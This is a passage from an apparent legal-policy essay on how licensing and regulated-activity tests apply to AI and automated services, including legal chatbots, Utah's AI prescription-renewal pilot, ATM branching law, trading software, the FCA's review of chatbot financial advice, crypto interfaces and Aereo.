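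Both sides have a reasonable argument. Illinois lets people represent themselves, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool for those who do. Kalish replies that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. The comparison is fair with respect to the advice, since ChatGPT responded to her own documents and dispute, as a lawyer would.

Two features of the case may limit what the court decides. First, Nippon Life relied on an older Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals instead of the 1917 statute that forbids corporations to provide legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. Second, Nippon Life was Dela Torre's opponent. Licensing exists mainly to protect clients from bad advice, and Dela Torre has not complained. Nippon Life's loss is the cost of answering the filings, which courts can also address by penalising the person who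 files them. Still, the problem is growing, and Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

### Decisions kept for clinicians

Several legislatures have reserved certain decisions for licensed humans, even if a machine could make them. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, software that health insurers use to review treatment requests may not deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may make that determination. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make adverse determinations.

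The Texas law lets software approve treatment, so it is narrower than a law that reserves all medical judgment for clinicians. This is sensible if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, and it keeps automated approvals fast. It does less to control unnecessary treatment. Such laws also rely on clinicians to really consider the refusals they sign, which they don't always do.

In August 2025, Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibited companies that same year from presenting an AI system as capable of providing professional mental health care. A company can reduce its risk under the Nevada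 law by changing its advertising, but to comply in Illinois it has to change what its product does. Illinois courts may still have to decide when a chatbot's sympathetic conversation becomes therapy.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has tried the opposite approach and suspended a reserved role under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for a company testing an AI service. Its first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, which uses a chatbot to renew them. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version the parties signed in October 2025, despite its title. The service started in January 2026.

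ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and answers questions about their medical history, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send a renewal to a pharmacy or pass the patient to a doctor. It covers 191 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, but may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

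Human review is meant to decline in stages. In the first, a clinician reviews each of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. In the second, the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quoted a legislator's principle of "doctor, not device", meaning that automation should support human judgment without replacing it. The principle fits the first stage better than the other two.

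The waiver removes much of the accountability that a licence adds. Utah agreed not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice. The prescription still carries a licensed clinician's name, but Utah also agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient.

The agreement preserves civil liability. Patients may seek any available remedy from Doctronic, which is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system and must cover the state's losses from claims. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, nevertheless finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors that injure patients. Her criticism seems right, because preserving existing remedies does not establish what standard of care a court should apply when no clinician examined the request.

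Early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is a lenient measure because one doctor's approval was enough. When the system escalated a case instead of renewing it, doctors considered the escalation overly cautious 31% of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

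Utah set a stricter standard for another company, Legion Health. The Utah Department of Commerce says doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before review becomes lighter. Doctronic's published figures would not meet this standard, although the two programmes may measure agreement differently.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months after the launch. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The absence of serious incidents is also little evidence that unsupervised prescribing is safe, because clinicians were still authorising every request, and they were still doing so about seven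 months into the programme.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial's immediate suspension, warning that patients who renew drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair told reporters that the board had learned of the programme from the news. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill, and the board and the department later set up a working group. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, also objected that the design replaces continuous human review with occasional checks. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

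Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, further refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). It goes further than Doctronic's because no doctor has already chosen the drug. Some other states are considering whether to license AI medical services directly.

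## Tests that list the regulated acts

A listed-acts test is a function-based test that applies a duty to anyone who performs an act the legislature has listed, such as receiving deposits, arranging a loan or giving investment advice. A general description of a profession, such as "the practice of law", leaves a court to work out which tasks it covers. A listed-acts test gives businesses more warning because they can compare the list with what their products do.

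The test can be hard to apply when a machine performs an act so differently from a person that a court has to decide whether it is still the same act. It can also be hard to apply when several companies divide the work so that none of them clearly does anything on the list. Both problems arose in the American litigation over cash machines.

### Cash machines as bank branches

Under the McFadden Act of 1927, an American national bank, which has a federal rather than a state charter, could open a branch only where state law would let a state bank do so. It also needed approval from the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, and as much capital as the law would require if each of its offices were a separate bank. The Act defined a branch to include any place of business "at which deposits are received, or checks paid, or money lent".

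In December 1974 the Comptroller ruled that cash machines and similar terminals away from a bank's premises were not branches. National banks could then put them in shops and factories, even across state lines, after giving 30 days' notice. By July 1975, 28 banks had announced plans for 155 terminals. An association of more than 7,300 banks sued, and a district court blocked the ruling. Judge Wilkey (1976), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the district court's decision in *Independent Bankers Ass'n of America v. Smith*.

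The Comptroller mainly argued that a customer at a terminal only sends instructions, and that the transaction takes place at the bank, which verifies the instructions and carries them out. The Comptroller added that a plastic card is not a check, and that a cash advance is not a new loan because the bank had already agreed to the credit.

Wilkey considered each of the three acts. On deposits, he relied on a 1969 Supreme Court case about a bank in Plant City, Florida, which sent an armoured car to collect customers' money and put a deposit box in a shopping centre. Under the bank's contracts, the money did not become a deposit until it reached the bank. The Court did not treat the contracts as decisive, because the service was equally convenient for customers no matter when the deposit legally began. Wilkey thought the same was true of a machine. He read "checks paid" as shorthand for all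 withdrawals, so it made no difference whether the customer used a card or a piece of paper. He reasoned that the bank lent money when the machine dispensed it, because interest began to run then.

On this reading, the definition would still apply if paper checks disappeared. That year, appeals courts in three other parts of the country also held that such terminals were branches.

However, the list was less clear than it looks. Trial judges in Colorado, Oklahoma and Illinois had decided that a machine dispensing cash did not pay checks, and their reading was closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. Wilkey rejected it because of the statute's purpose. Congress had wanted state and national banks to compete on equal terms, and a bank with convenient machines would attract customers whether or not they used paper. A court applying an old list to a new machine will often need to consider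 purpose, so the list does not remove the uncertainty that defenders of formal tests complain about, but it does reduce it, because the judges were arguing about three acts instead of the whole business of banking.

The branching rules in this case mainly protected banks from one another and let each state decide how far its larger banks could spread. They had little to do with the person using the machine. Wilkey accepted that the Comptroller's policy might be a technological step forward, but thought Congress had left the choice to the states. Under his ruling, a national bank could still install the machines wherever state banks could, but the machines were subject to the capital rule, which made little sense for a machine in a supermarket. The case is good evidence that a list of acts can still apply to technology its drafters didn't know, but much weaker evidence that the duties attached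 to the list will still be worth having.

### The supermarket's machine

Wilkey also had to explain why a mailbox or a telephone was not a branch, since customers could use those to send instructions too. He answered that a bank must have "established" the facility, which he took to mean that the bank owned or rented it. The Comptroller adopted this wording in 1976 and put it into a regulation in 1982.

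In January 1983 Marine Midland, a national bank, agreed with the supermarket chain Wegmans that the bank's customers could use a machine in the Wegmans store in Canandaigua, New York. New York law forbade banks to open branches in a town of 50,000 people or fewer if another bank had its principal office there. Canandaigua had about 11,000 people and was home to the Canandaigua National Bank. That bank and a bankers' association sued, and a district judge barred Marine Midland from using the machine.

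The Second Circuit decided the appeal in *Independent Bankers Association of New York State Inc v. Marine Midland Bank* (1985). The machine took deposits from Marine Midland customers and gave them cash withdrawals and credit card advances, so it did everything on the 1927 list. But Wegmans owned the machine, put its logo on it, filled it with cash and maintained it, and customers of many other banks also used it. The court ruled that the machine was not a branch of Marine Midland.

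Chief Judge Wilfred Feinberg did not think the statute's wording settled the matter, because Congress could not have foreseen computers in 1927 and a literal reading would produce odd results. A supermarket that cashed a check after telephoning the customer's bank was apparently not a branch, but a machine that did the same thing instantly would be. Home computers would soon offer some of the same services, and calling them branches would "defy common sense". He therefore deferred to the Comptroller's regulation, which banks had relied on in building shared networks.

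The rival banks argued that Marine Midland did rent the machine, because it paid Wegmans a fee each time a customer used it. Feinberg compared the fee to the charge for a telephone call. The fee gave the bank no property right in the machine, and if it counted as rent, every bank in a shared network would be renting every machine in it.

He conceded that the distinction between owning a machine and using it was "perhaps arbitrary" and might depend on how companies wrote their agreements, but he liked that it was a bright line. It was also a return to a formal test. The result depended on who held title to the equipment, even though a customer could do the same things at a Wegmans machine as at one owned by Marine Midland, and the threat to Canandaigua's local bank was much the same. The regulation kept the list of acts but added a formal condition that a bank could avoid by making a deal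 with a shop.

The decision may still have been right. The bank did not choose where the machine went or who else could use it, so Wegmans did control it in ways that mattered commercially. But that control gave the bank's competitors no more protection.

### Congress exempts the machine

Congress settled the question in 1996 by amending the definition of a branch to exclude automated teller machines and "remote service units", so it no longer mattered who owned the machine. Congress had already weakened the policy behind the old rule in 1994, when it loosened the limits on branching across state lines.

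The amendment exempted a named technology from a test based on acts. That was a sensible way to end a duty that no longer had much purpose, and only a legislature could do it so cleanly. But it came 22 years after the Comptroller tried to reach nearly the same result in his 1974 ruling. Wilkey's insistence on the statute led to two decades of litigation and awkward ownership arrangements, but it left the decision with the legislature, which was entitled to make it.

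The exemption was safe for customers because the bank still owed them their deposits, and a separate federal law of 1978 limited their losses when a thief used their card. A legislature that exempts a machine from a list of regulated acts should check whether any other law protects the people who use it.

### Trading signals from a program

It is harder to tell whether a machine is giving advice than whether it is taking deposits. American law requires "commodity trading advisors" to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The definition covers anyone who makes a business of advising others, for pay, on whether to trade futures, including through publications or electronic media.

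In the 1990s Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO Financial, sold a program called Recurrence that used market prices to generate signals to buy or sell currency futures. Its advertising promised large profits at little risk and urged customers to follow every signal without second-guessing it. The CFTC sued, and in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) the Second Circuit held that AVCO's advertising was fraudulent and that the company should have registered as an adviser.

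Nobody at AVCO decided that a particular customer should sell Swiss francs one morning. The company's staff had finished their work before the customer switched on the computer, and the same timing helped the publisher in the German contract-generator case. But the American definition depended only on whether the company was in the business of advising people about trades. AVCO met that definition even though every customer received the same program.

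AVCO also argued that the registration rule violated its right to free speech. The court rejected this because AVCO told customers to obey Recurrence's signals, whereas a newsletter gives readers opinions to think about. Customers were meant to use almost no judgment of their own, so the signals worked more like commands to a machine than like arguments. The same reasoning fits a chatbot that names a trade for the user to carry out by pressing a button, but it would not extend easily to one that explains the case for and against a trade.

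*Vartuli* is a useful precedent, but in some respects an easy case. AVCO sold a product with only one purpose, so it could hardly deny that advising on trades was its business. A company whose program also writes poetry and fixes spreadsheets has a better argument that advising on trades is not its business. Robo-advisers, whose software manages whole portfolios, raise the separate problem of what duty of loyalty their operators owe.

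In the same year, the CFTC also exempted advisers from registration if they neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to a client's circumstances. A seller of standard trading signals may therefore no longer have to register, but still may not lie about the profits. This division seems fair because honesty matters to every customer, while registration matters most when the adviser knows the client's affairs or controls the money.

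### Chatbots and the British perimeter

Britain bases almost all of its financial regulation on listed acts. A firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, "by way of business". The boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't is called the regulatory perimeter. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a departing senior official, to examine how AI might change retail finance. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), found the activity-based foundation "broadly sound". The test applies to anyone who performs the activity, whether a bank, a technology company or "even a dentist", and whatever technology they use.

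He nevertheless identified three ways AI puts pressure on the regulatory perimeter. The first is that general-purpose AI may influence people's financial decisions without clearly performing a regulated activity. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to combine two pensions may act on the answer and have nowhere to complain if it was wrong.

Regulated firms also face unequal competition. They told the review that the rules stop them offering the kind of personal help that people can get from an unregulated chatbot. Britain has looked for a middle way since the last decade's debate over access to advice. Firms may now offer "targeted support", which makes recommendations to groups of people with similar characteristics, whereas a chatbot can respond to one person's income and debts.

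Finally, the ways AI companies make money may blur the boundary. Mills mentions subscriptions, referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing. If a chatbot company earns a fee whenever a user opens a recommended savings account, its business starts to look like a broker's and may become well established before the regulator responds. The tests were also designed for separate roles, such as adviser and broker, but a single chatbot conversation can involve several of them.

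### What consumers think protects them

The review commissioned an online survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026. Of those who managed their finances in some way, 16% used AI to help. Most used it to explain, summarise or compare information. But one in five of those who used AI for personal finance had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements, which makes it much easier for a chatbot to give advice about an individual's circumstances.

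26% of respondents agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. People were less willing to use AI as it became more independent. 36% would use a tool that assisted them, 30% one that acted with their permission, and 20% one that acted by itself. These answers are about imagined products, so they are a rough guide to what people will do.

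The more important finding is that only 40% of respondents knew they would have no formal route for recourse if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose AI service for financial advice. The rest believed they had some protection or did not know. In *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, Grice (2026) separately reports that 40% of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots.

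### Mills's first recommendation

Mills's first recommendation was that the FCA consider reviewing, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose AI outside the perimeter. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers would examine how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation, what makes a general-purpose tool operate "by way of business", and how the rules on promoting and arranging financial products apply. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

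He suggested that the FCA seek more powers in the longer term. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring full authorisation. He also wanted the FCA to have direct powers under the consumer and digital-markets legislation that the competition authority now enforces.

This programme is cautious, and the FCA has been more so. By October 2026 it was incorporating six of the review's recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said that it would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)). This position fits Mills's view that guidance could clarify the present rules, but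 it is hard to reconcile with asking for new powers.

The FCA has instead asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". A good disclaimer might correct the mistaken beliefs found in the survey, but it would not compensate anyone for bad advice, and the Texas disclaimers on legal software did not either.

### Is a chatbot already giving regulated advice?

Some critics think the FCA is asking the wrong question, because chatbots may already be inside the regulatory perimeter. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. The solicitor Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", and tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. Members of the House of Lords have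 also pressed the FCA on the regulation of ChatGPT (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*).

The critics have a good argument based on the definition. Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's individual circumstances. If a person uploads a bank statement and a pension summary, and a chatbot recommends a particular fund, its response appears to fit that description. A human who gave the same response for a fee would need authorisation. On this view, the list already covers what the chatbot does, and the regulator is declining to apply it.

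The best defence of the FCA is the requirement that a firm act by way of business. An AI company is certainly in business, but if it sells a tool that will discuss almost anything, giving financial advice isn't obviously part of that business. Mills wanted lawyers to examine this point. The defence is fairly strong for a chatbot that explains what a pension is. It weakens if the company advertises financial help, connects the chatbot to users' bank accounts or takes a commission, since each is a deliberate step into finance.

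A strict reading would also have drawbacks. If every personal recommendation required authorisation, AI companies might block financial questions. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, so the alternative to a chatbot is often no advice at all. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk, who doubts that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would close the gap. He is probably right that access alone is not enough, but that is a reason to require competent advice, and the present position requires neither competence nor authorisation.

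### "Technology provider" is only a label

The FCA took a firmer line on AI agents when it published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, and Parliament sets the regulatory boundary. A company should look at what its agent does. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice.

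Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, says that an agent becomes subject to regulation when it stops giving information and starts acting. This rule of thumb is helpful because moving money or arranging a loan is much easier to identify than advice. But it is too lenient on companies whose products only talk, because advice and promotion are also on the list of regulated acts and neither requires the agent to carry out a transaction.

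The FCA also noted that some products will need authorisation at launch, while others may need it later as they develop. The second case is especially likely with software. An update could allow a mortgage comparison tool to apply for a mortgage, without any change in the company's name, staff or contracts. A listed-acts test works well here, provided that someone checks the product again after the update. The regulator says it will keep assessing services as they change.

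Its statement is right about labels, and a court would probably agree, as the French judges did in the Exlinea case. The harder problem is a company that describes itself accurately and has arranged its business to avoid performing the listed acts.

### Splitting up a broker's work

Unbundling, or splitting a service among several companies, can take the service outside a list of regulated acts even when everyone applies the list honestly. An ordinary stockbroker may recommend a share, take the customer's order, hold the money, find a seller and complete the trade. If five companies each do a different one of these things, the customer gets the same result, but it's possible that none of the companies legally counts as a broker.

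The Wegmans machine was an early example. The rival banks also claimed that the supermarket was breaking New York law by running a banking business without permission. The district judge thought that Wegmans was at most an agent for the banks, which were still doing the banking. The Second Circuit considered this an important and unsettled question of state law and left it to the state courts. Marine Midland had no branch because the machine belonged to Wegmans, and whether Wegmans was a bank remained unsettled. Customers were not much worse off, since a regulated bank still held their money, but the danger is greater when no regulated firm is left.

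Crypto trading comes close to that. A user can keep crypto assets in a "self-custodial" wallet, where only the user has the private key needed to move them. To trade, the user chooses what to buy, how much and at what price on a website or app. The interface turns these choices into commands that a blockchain can read, the user signs them with the wallet, and automated software on the blockchain carries out the trade. The company behind the interface usually charges a percentage of each transaction.

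American law requires a broker to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and defines a broker as anyone in the business of effecting securities transactions for others. On 13 April 2026 the agency's staff explained when they would not object to an interface company operating without registration, in the SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026). The statement covers crypto assets that are securities. To rely on it, a company must not do, or claim to do, any of the following:

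- negotiate the terms of a transaction
- solicit specific transactions
- recommend investments or give advice
- arrange financing
- process trade documents
- value assets independently
- hold, handle or have access to users' money or assets
- execute or settle transactions
- take or route orders

A company that does any one of these things loses the benefit of the statement. The statement therefore covers only the work of preparing a trade for the user to sign.

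The SEC staff distinguish preparing a command from executing it, although the company may choose the default trading venue that receives the command. A user who presses "swap" may not notice any difference between this and a broker routing an order. The staff's distinction resembles the Comptroller's argument about cash machines, which Wilkey dismissed as a difference of form.

But the argument is better this time, because the bank in the earlier case owned the machine and also performed the transaction, while an interface company never has access to the user's assets. It therefore cannot steal them or lose them in a bankruptcy, and protecting customers from those risks is one of the main purposes of regulating brokers. Other purposes still apply, since the company can steer users towards a venue it owns or offer them poor prices.

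The staff dealt with much of this by attaching conditions, some of which closely resemble a broker's duties. The company must charge a fixed fee that is the same for every product and venue, which rules out payments from trading firms for sending them business. It must disclose conflicts of interest, vet the venues it connects to, and let users sort the available routes by objective factors such as price. It must also state prominently that the SEC does not register or regulate it in this role.

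One condition bars the company from describing a route as having the "best price" or being the "most reliable", because that would be a kind of recommendation. A broker normally has to seek good terms for a client, but the interface company has to leave the choice to the user, who may be less able to make it. Unbundling here has passed part of the broker's work to the customer, and the conditions prevent the company from taking it on.

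The interface's software must also follow objective parameters that the company has disclosed in advance and that others can verify. It may not exercise discretion over transactions, apart from the functions the staff describe. An AI agent that decided what its user should buy would not qualify, so its developer would have to consider the ordinary definition of a broker and probably the rules for investment advisers too.

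The conditions are also weaker than duties because the statement has no legal force. The Commission has neither approved nor disapproved it, and it lapses after five years unless the Commission acts. A company that breaks a condition loses the staff's assurance that they will not object, but the breach does not by itself give an injured customer a claim. The statement also does not require the company to hold capital to pay such claims, as a registered broker would have to.

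Legislators can write the list in ways that make unbundling harder. The 1927 banking definition joined its three acts with "or", so a machine that only took deposits was still a branch. Legislators can also list preparatory work. Britain's regulated activities include credit broking and arranging, so a firm that only introduces borrowers to lenders may need authorisation even though it never lends. Or they can impose fewer duties on people who do only part of the work, as American bankruptcy law does for those who prepare forms.

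A list of preparatory acts is hard to limit. Almost any transaction also depends on a telephone company, a web host and the maker of the user's device, and few people would want to license them all as brokers. Wilkey's "owned or rented" condition was one attempt to set a limit, and Marine Midland was later able to do business in a way that the condition did not cover.

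## Tests that ask what a service resembles or controls

A company can avoid every act on a list of regulated activities and still run a business that its customers cannot tell apart from a regulated one. Courts have dealt with such companies through two other function-based tests. Under a resemblance test, courts ask whether a new service is, for practical purposes, the same as one the law already regulates. Under a control test, they ask whether an operator that claims only to connect providers with customers decides the essential terms of the service, such as the price.

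A judge can go through a list one item at a time. A resemblance test requires the judge to compare whole businesses, choosing what to compare the newcomer with and deciding which differences matter. A control test requires a close look at how the operator deals with its suppliers, and it can make the operator responsible for other people's work.

### Cable television

The main American cases on resemblance come from copyright law, where the duty is to get permission before performing someone's work in public. In 1960 most households in Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia, watched television through a company called Fortnightly. Hills kept most distant stations from reaching ordinary rooftop antennas, so Fortnightly put its own antennas on the hills and ran cables to subscribers' homes. It charged $3.75 to $5 a month for five stations 52 to 82 miles away. United Artists had licensed those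 stations to broadcast its films, but Fortnightly had no licence from anyone, and United Artists sued.

In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a cable company performed the films it carried, under a copyright statute from 1909, before television existed. The appeals court had asked how much Fortnightly did to bring the films to viewers. Justice Potter Stewart rejected that test because it would also make liable a landlord who puts up a shared antenna or a company that makes television sets. He asked instead what function cable served. He reasoned that broadcasters perform because they choose programmes and send them out, while viewers only receive them. A householder who built an antenna on a hill and ran a cable home would not be performing, and Stewart saw no reason to treat a company differently for building the antenna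 for its customers.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Teleprompter v. CBS* in 1974. One of the cable systems in that case carried signals more than 450 miles, too far for any rooftop antenna to receive them because of the earth's curvature. The appeals court considered such a system "functionally equivalent to a broadcaster". The Supreme Court disagreed and called the system's work "essentially a viewer function" regardless of distance. It also gave no weight to the company's choice of which stations to carry, because the company passed on everything those stations sent.

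Both courts in *Teleprompter* already relied on resemblance, but they chose different comparisons. The appeals judges found that long-distance cable resembled a broadcaster, while the Supreme Court found that it resembled a viewer's antenna. The appeals judges had the better argument, because subscribers were paying for distant signals that they could not receive at home.

Congress had been working on a new copyright law since 1955, and in 1976 it overturned both decisions. Under the new definition, anyone who shows a programme's images or makes its sounds audible performs it, and the performance is public if they transmit it to the public "by means of any device or process". Congress also gave cable companies a compulsory licence, which let them retransmit broadcasts without the copyright holders' consent if they paid a fee set by law and followed certain other rules.

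### Aereo's antennas

Aereo offered broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee. A subscriber picked a programme from a list on Aereo's website. A server then assigned that subscriber one of thousands of dime-sized antennas in a central warehouse and tuned it to the right channel. Other equipment turned the signal into data, which the server saved in a folder reserved for that subscriber. A few seconds later, the server began streaming the saved copy. If two people watched the same programme, Aereo used two antennas and made two copies.

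One large antenna could have served everybody, but using a separate one for each customer supported Aereo's legal argument. Aereo said that it only supplied equipment, like a shop that sells antennas and video recorders, and that its customers performed the programs. It also argued that even if it did perform them, the performance was private because each transmission went to a single person from that person's own copy. The trial court refused to stop the service, and the appeals court agreed that the transmissions were private.

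On 25 June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three. Justice Breyer (2014), in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc*, conceded that the statute's words alone did not clearly separate a company that performs from one that supplies equipment. He relied on the statute's purpose, which was to bring cable systems within copyright law. Like a cable company, Aereo sold a way to watch broadcasts almost live, used its own equipment outside its customers' homes, and carried whatever the stations sent.

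Breyer accepted that there was one real difference between Aereo and a cable system. A cable system sent every channel to every home all the time, so customers who turned the knob were choosing among signals that had already reached the television set. Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber's click started the machinery that fetched the signal. Breyer thought this difference could not matter when it was "invisible to subscriber and broadcaster alike".

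He rejected the argument about private copies for a similar reason. He asked why, if Aereo was right, cable companies couldn't switch to the same technology and carry on their business free of copyright restrictions. This was his best point, because if a company can avoid a duty by duplicating its equipment, without changing what customers receive, the duty will not last long once competitors notice.

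His opinion was less helpful on the limits of the comparison. He wrote that a user's role in choosing the content might well matter for other kinds of service, but gave little guidance on when. He also left open how the law would treat services whose customers mainly pay to store files remotely.

### Guilt by resemblance

Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Am. Broad. v. Aereo* (2014), argued that a company directly infringes copyright only through a deliberate act aimed at the copyrighted work. In practice, this usually depends on who chose the content. A copy shop is not directly liable when a customer copies a famous photograph, because the customer chose what to copy. Netflix is directly liable for any infringing films it offers, since it selects them. Scalia compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

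In dissent, Justice Scalia called the majority's approach "guilt by resemblance" and complained that it lacked criteria. If the test was whether a service showed live television, Aereo could escape it by making subscribers wait until each programme had finished. A test based on recording broadcasts at a user's request would cover remote video recorders, which the majority said it was not deciding. That left courts with only a general weighing of the circumstances, and he predicted they would need "years, perhaps decades" to work out which automated systems the ruling covered.

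The complaint about criteria is fair, but the example of the delay is weaker than Scalia thought. Someone who wants to watch a football match live will not pay much to see it after it ends, so a delay would have made Aereo give up a large part of what it sold. Exlinea, the French car-auction site, escaped the auction rules by using a confirmation button, which cost it far less. A resemblance test can work even when evasion is possible, as long as evasion is expensive for the company.

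Scalia's own rule is clearer, but Aereo's system complied with it. He still shared the majority's feeling that the service ought not to be allowed, and noted that the broadcasters had other claims pending, including one that Aereo was secondarily liable for its subscribers' performances. If those claims failed, Congress could close the loophole.

### A burden without the privilege

After the ruling, Aereo suspended its service. On 9 July 2014 it told the trial court that if it had to bear a cable company's burdens, it should also have the benefits, as JD Supra recounts. It claimed the compulsory licence and sent its accounts to the Copyright Office, which administers the scheme. The office still believed that internet services did not qualify, but it put the request on hold, according to Next TV's *Judge Denies Aereo Request for Emergency Action*. The trial court ruled against Aereo on this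 claim that October.

Another internet service, FilmOn, made the same argument in several courts and won once, before a trial judge in California. Judge O'Scannlain (2017) reversed that decision for the Ninth Circuit in *Fox Television Stations v. Aereokiller*. He counted at least seven federal courts that had considered the question, and only the California judge had sided with the internet services.

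FilmOn argued that the licence should cover any technology, as the duty did. O'Scannlain replied that Congress had written the two provisions differently. The duty covers any device or process "now known or later developed", while the licence covers only a "cable system", which the statute defines in detail. Congress had also created separate licences for satellite companies, which would have been unnecessary if the cable licence covered everyone. He found the definition ambiguous about the internet and deferred to the Copyright Office. In his view, a broad duty and a narrow licence were "perfectly coherent" because both protected copyright holders.

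That is a persuasive reading of the statute, but it fits poorly with the reasoning in *Aereo*. Congress had imposed the duty and granted the licence in the same law. Cable companies could no longer take programmes for free, but they could buy them at a fixed price, which the Copyright Office considered very small compared with their revenue. Internet services got the duty without the licence, so they had to negotiate with the copyright holders. If Aereo's "overwhelming likeness" to cable justified imposing the duty on it, a court needed some reason other than the name "cable system" to refuse it the licence.

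The courts had a reason not to extend the licence to every website. It came at the expense of copyright holders, whom the duty protected, and extending it would have forced them to sell to many more companies at a low price. A privilege of this kind, which mainly benefits the intermediary, should need its own justification.

The answer is different when the privilege benefits the client. Suppose a court held the operator of a legal chatbot to a lawyer's duty of care. The court might then have to decide whether a customer's opponent in a lawsuit could demand the customer's conversations with the chatbot, since an opponent generally can't demand a client's conversations with a lawyer. Refusing confidentiality would hurt the customer, and it would make little sense to protect customers from bad advice while letting their opponents read what they had asked.

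### Uber and Airbnb

The best-known control cases are European. EU law generally lets an online business (an "information society service") based in one member state serve customers in the others without those states' permission. Transport is an exception, and each country may license its own taxis. A city such as Barcelona could therefore apply its licensing rules to Uber only if Uber was a transport service rather than an online service.

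Barcelona's taxi drivers' association sued Uber in 2014 over a service in which unlicensed drivers carried passengers in their own cars. Uber said it only connected drivers with passengers. In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that connecting them is, in principle, a separate service from driving. But it held that Uber's app was part of a transport service, because Uber organised the whole service and had "decisive influence" over the conditions in which drivers worked.

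Two years later the same court considered Airbnb. The company charged a commission for putting hosts in contact with guests, according to WageIndicator's *AIRBNB Ireland / Court of Justice of the European Union* (2019). A French tourism association had complained that Airbnb had no estate agent's licence. This time the judges found that the company was an online intermediary. MercoPress' *Airbnb is an information society service rather than a property broker* (2019) reports that they distinguished it from Uber by how much control it had over transactions.

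| | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Set at least the maximum fare | Left the rent to hosts and offered an optional estimate |
| Suppliers | Selected the drivers | Did not select the hosts or the homes |
| Market without the platform | These drivers and passengers would not have done business | Hosts and guests could use estate agents, classified advertisements and other websites |
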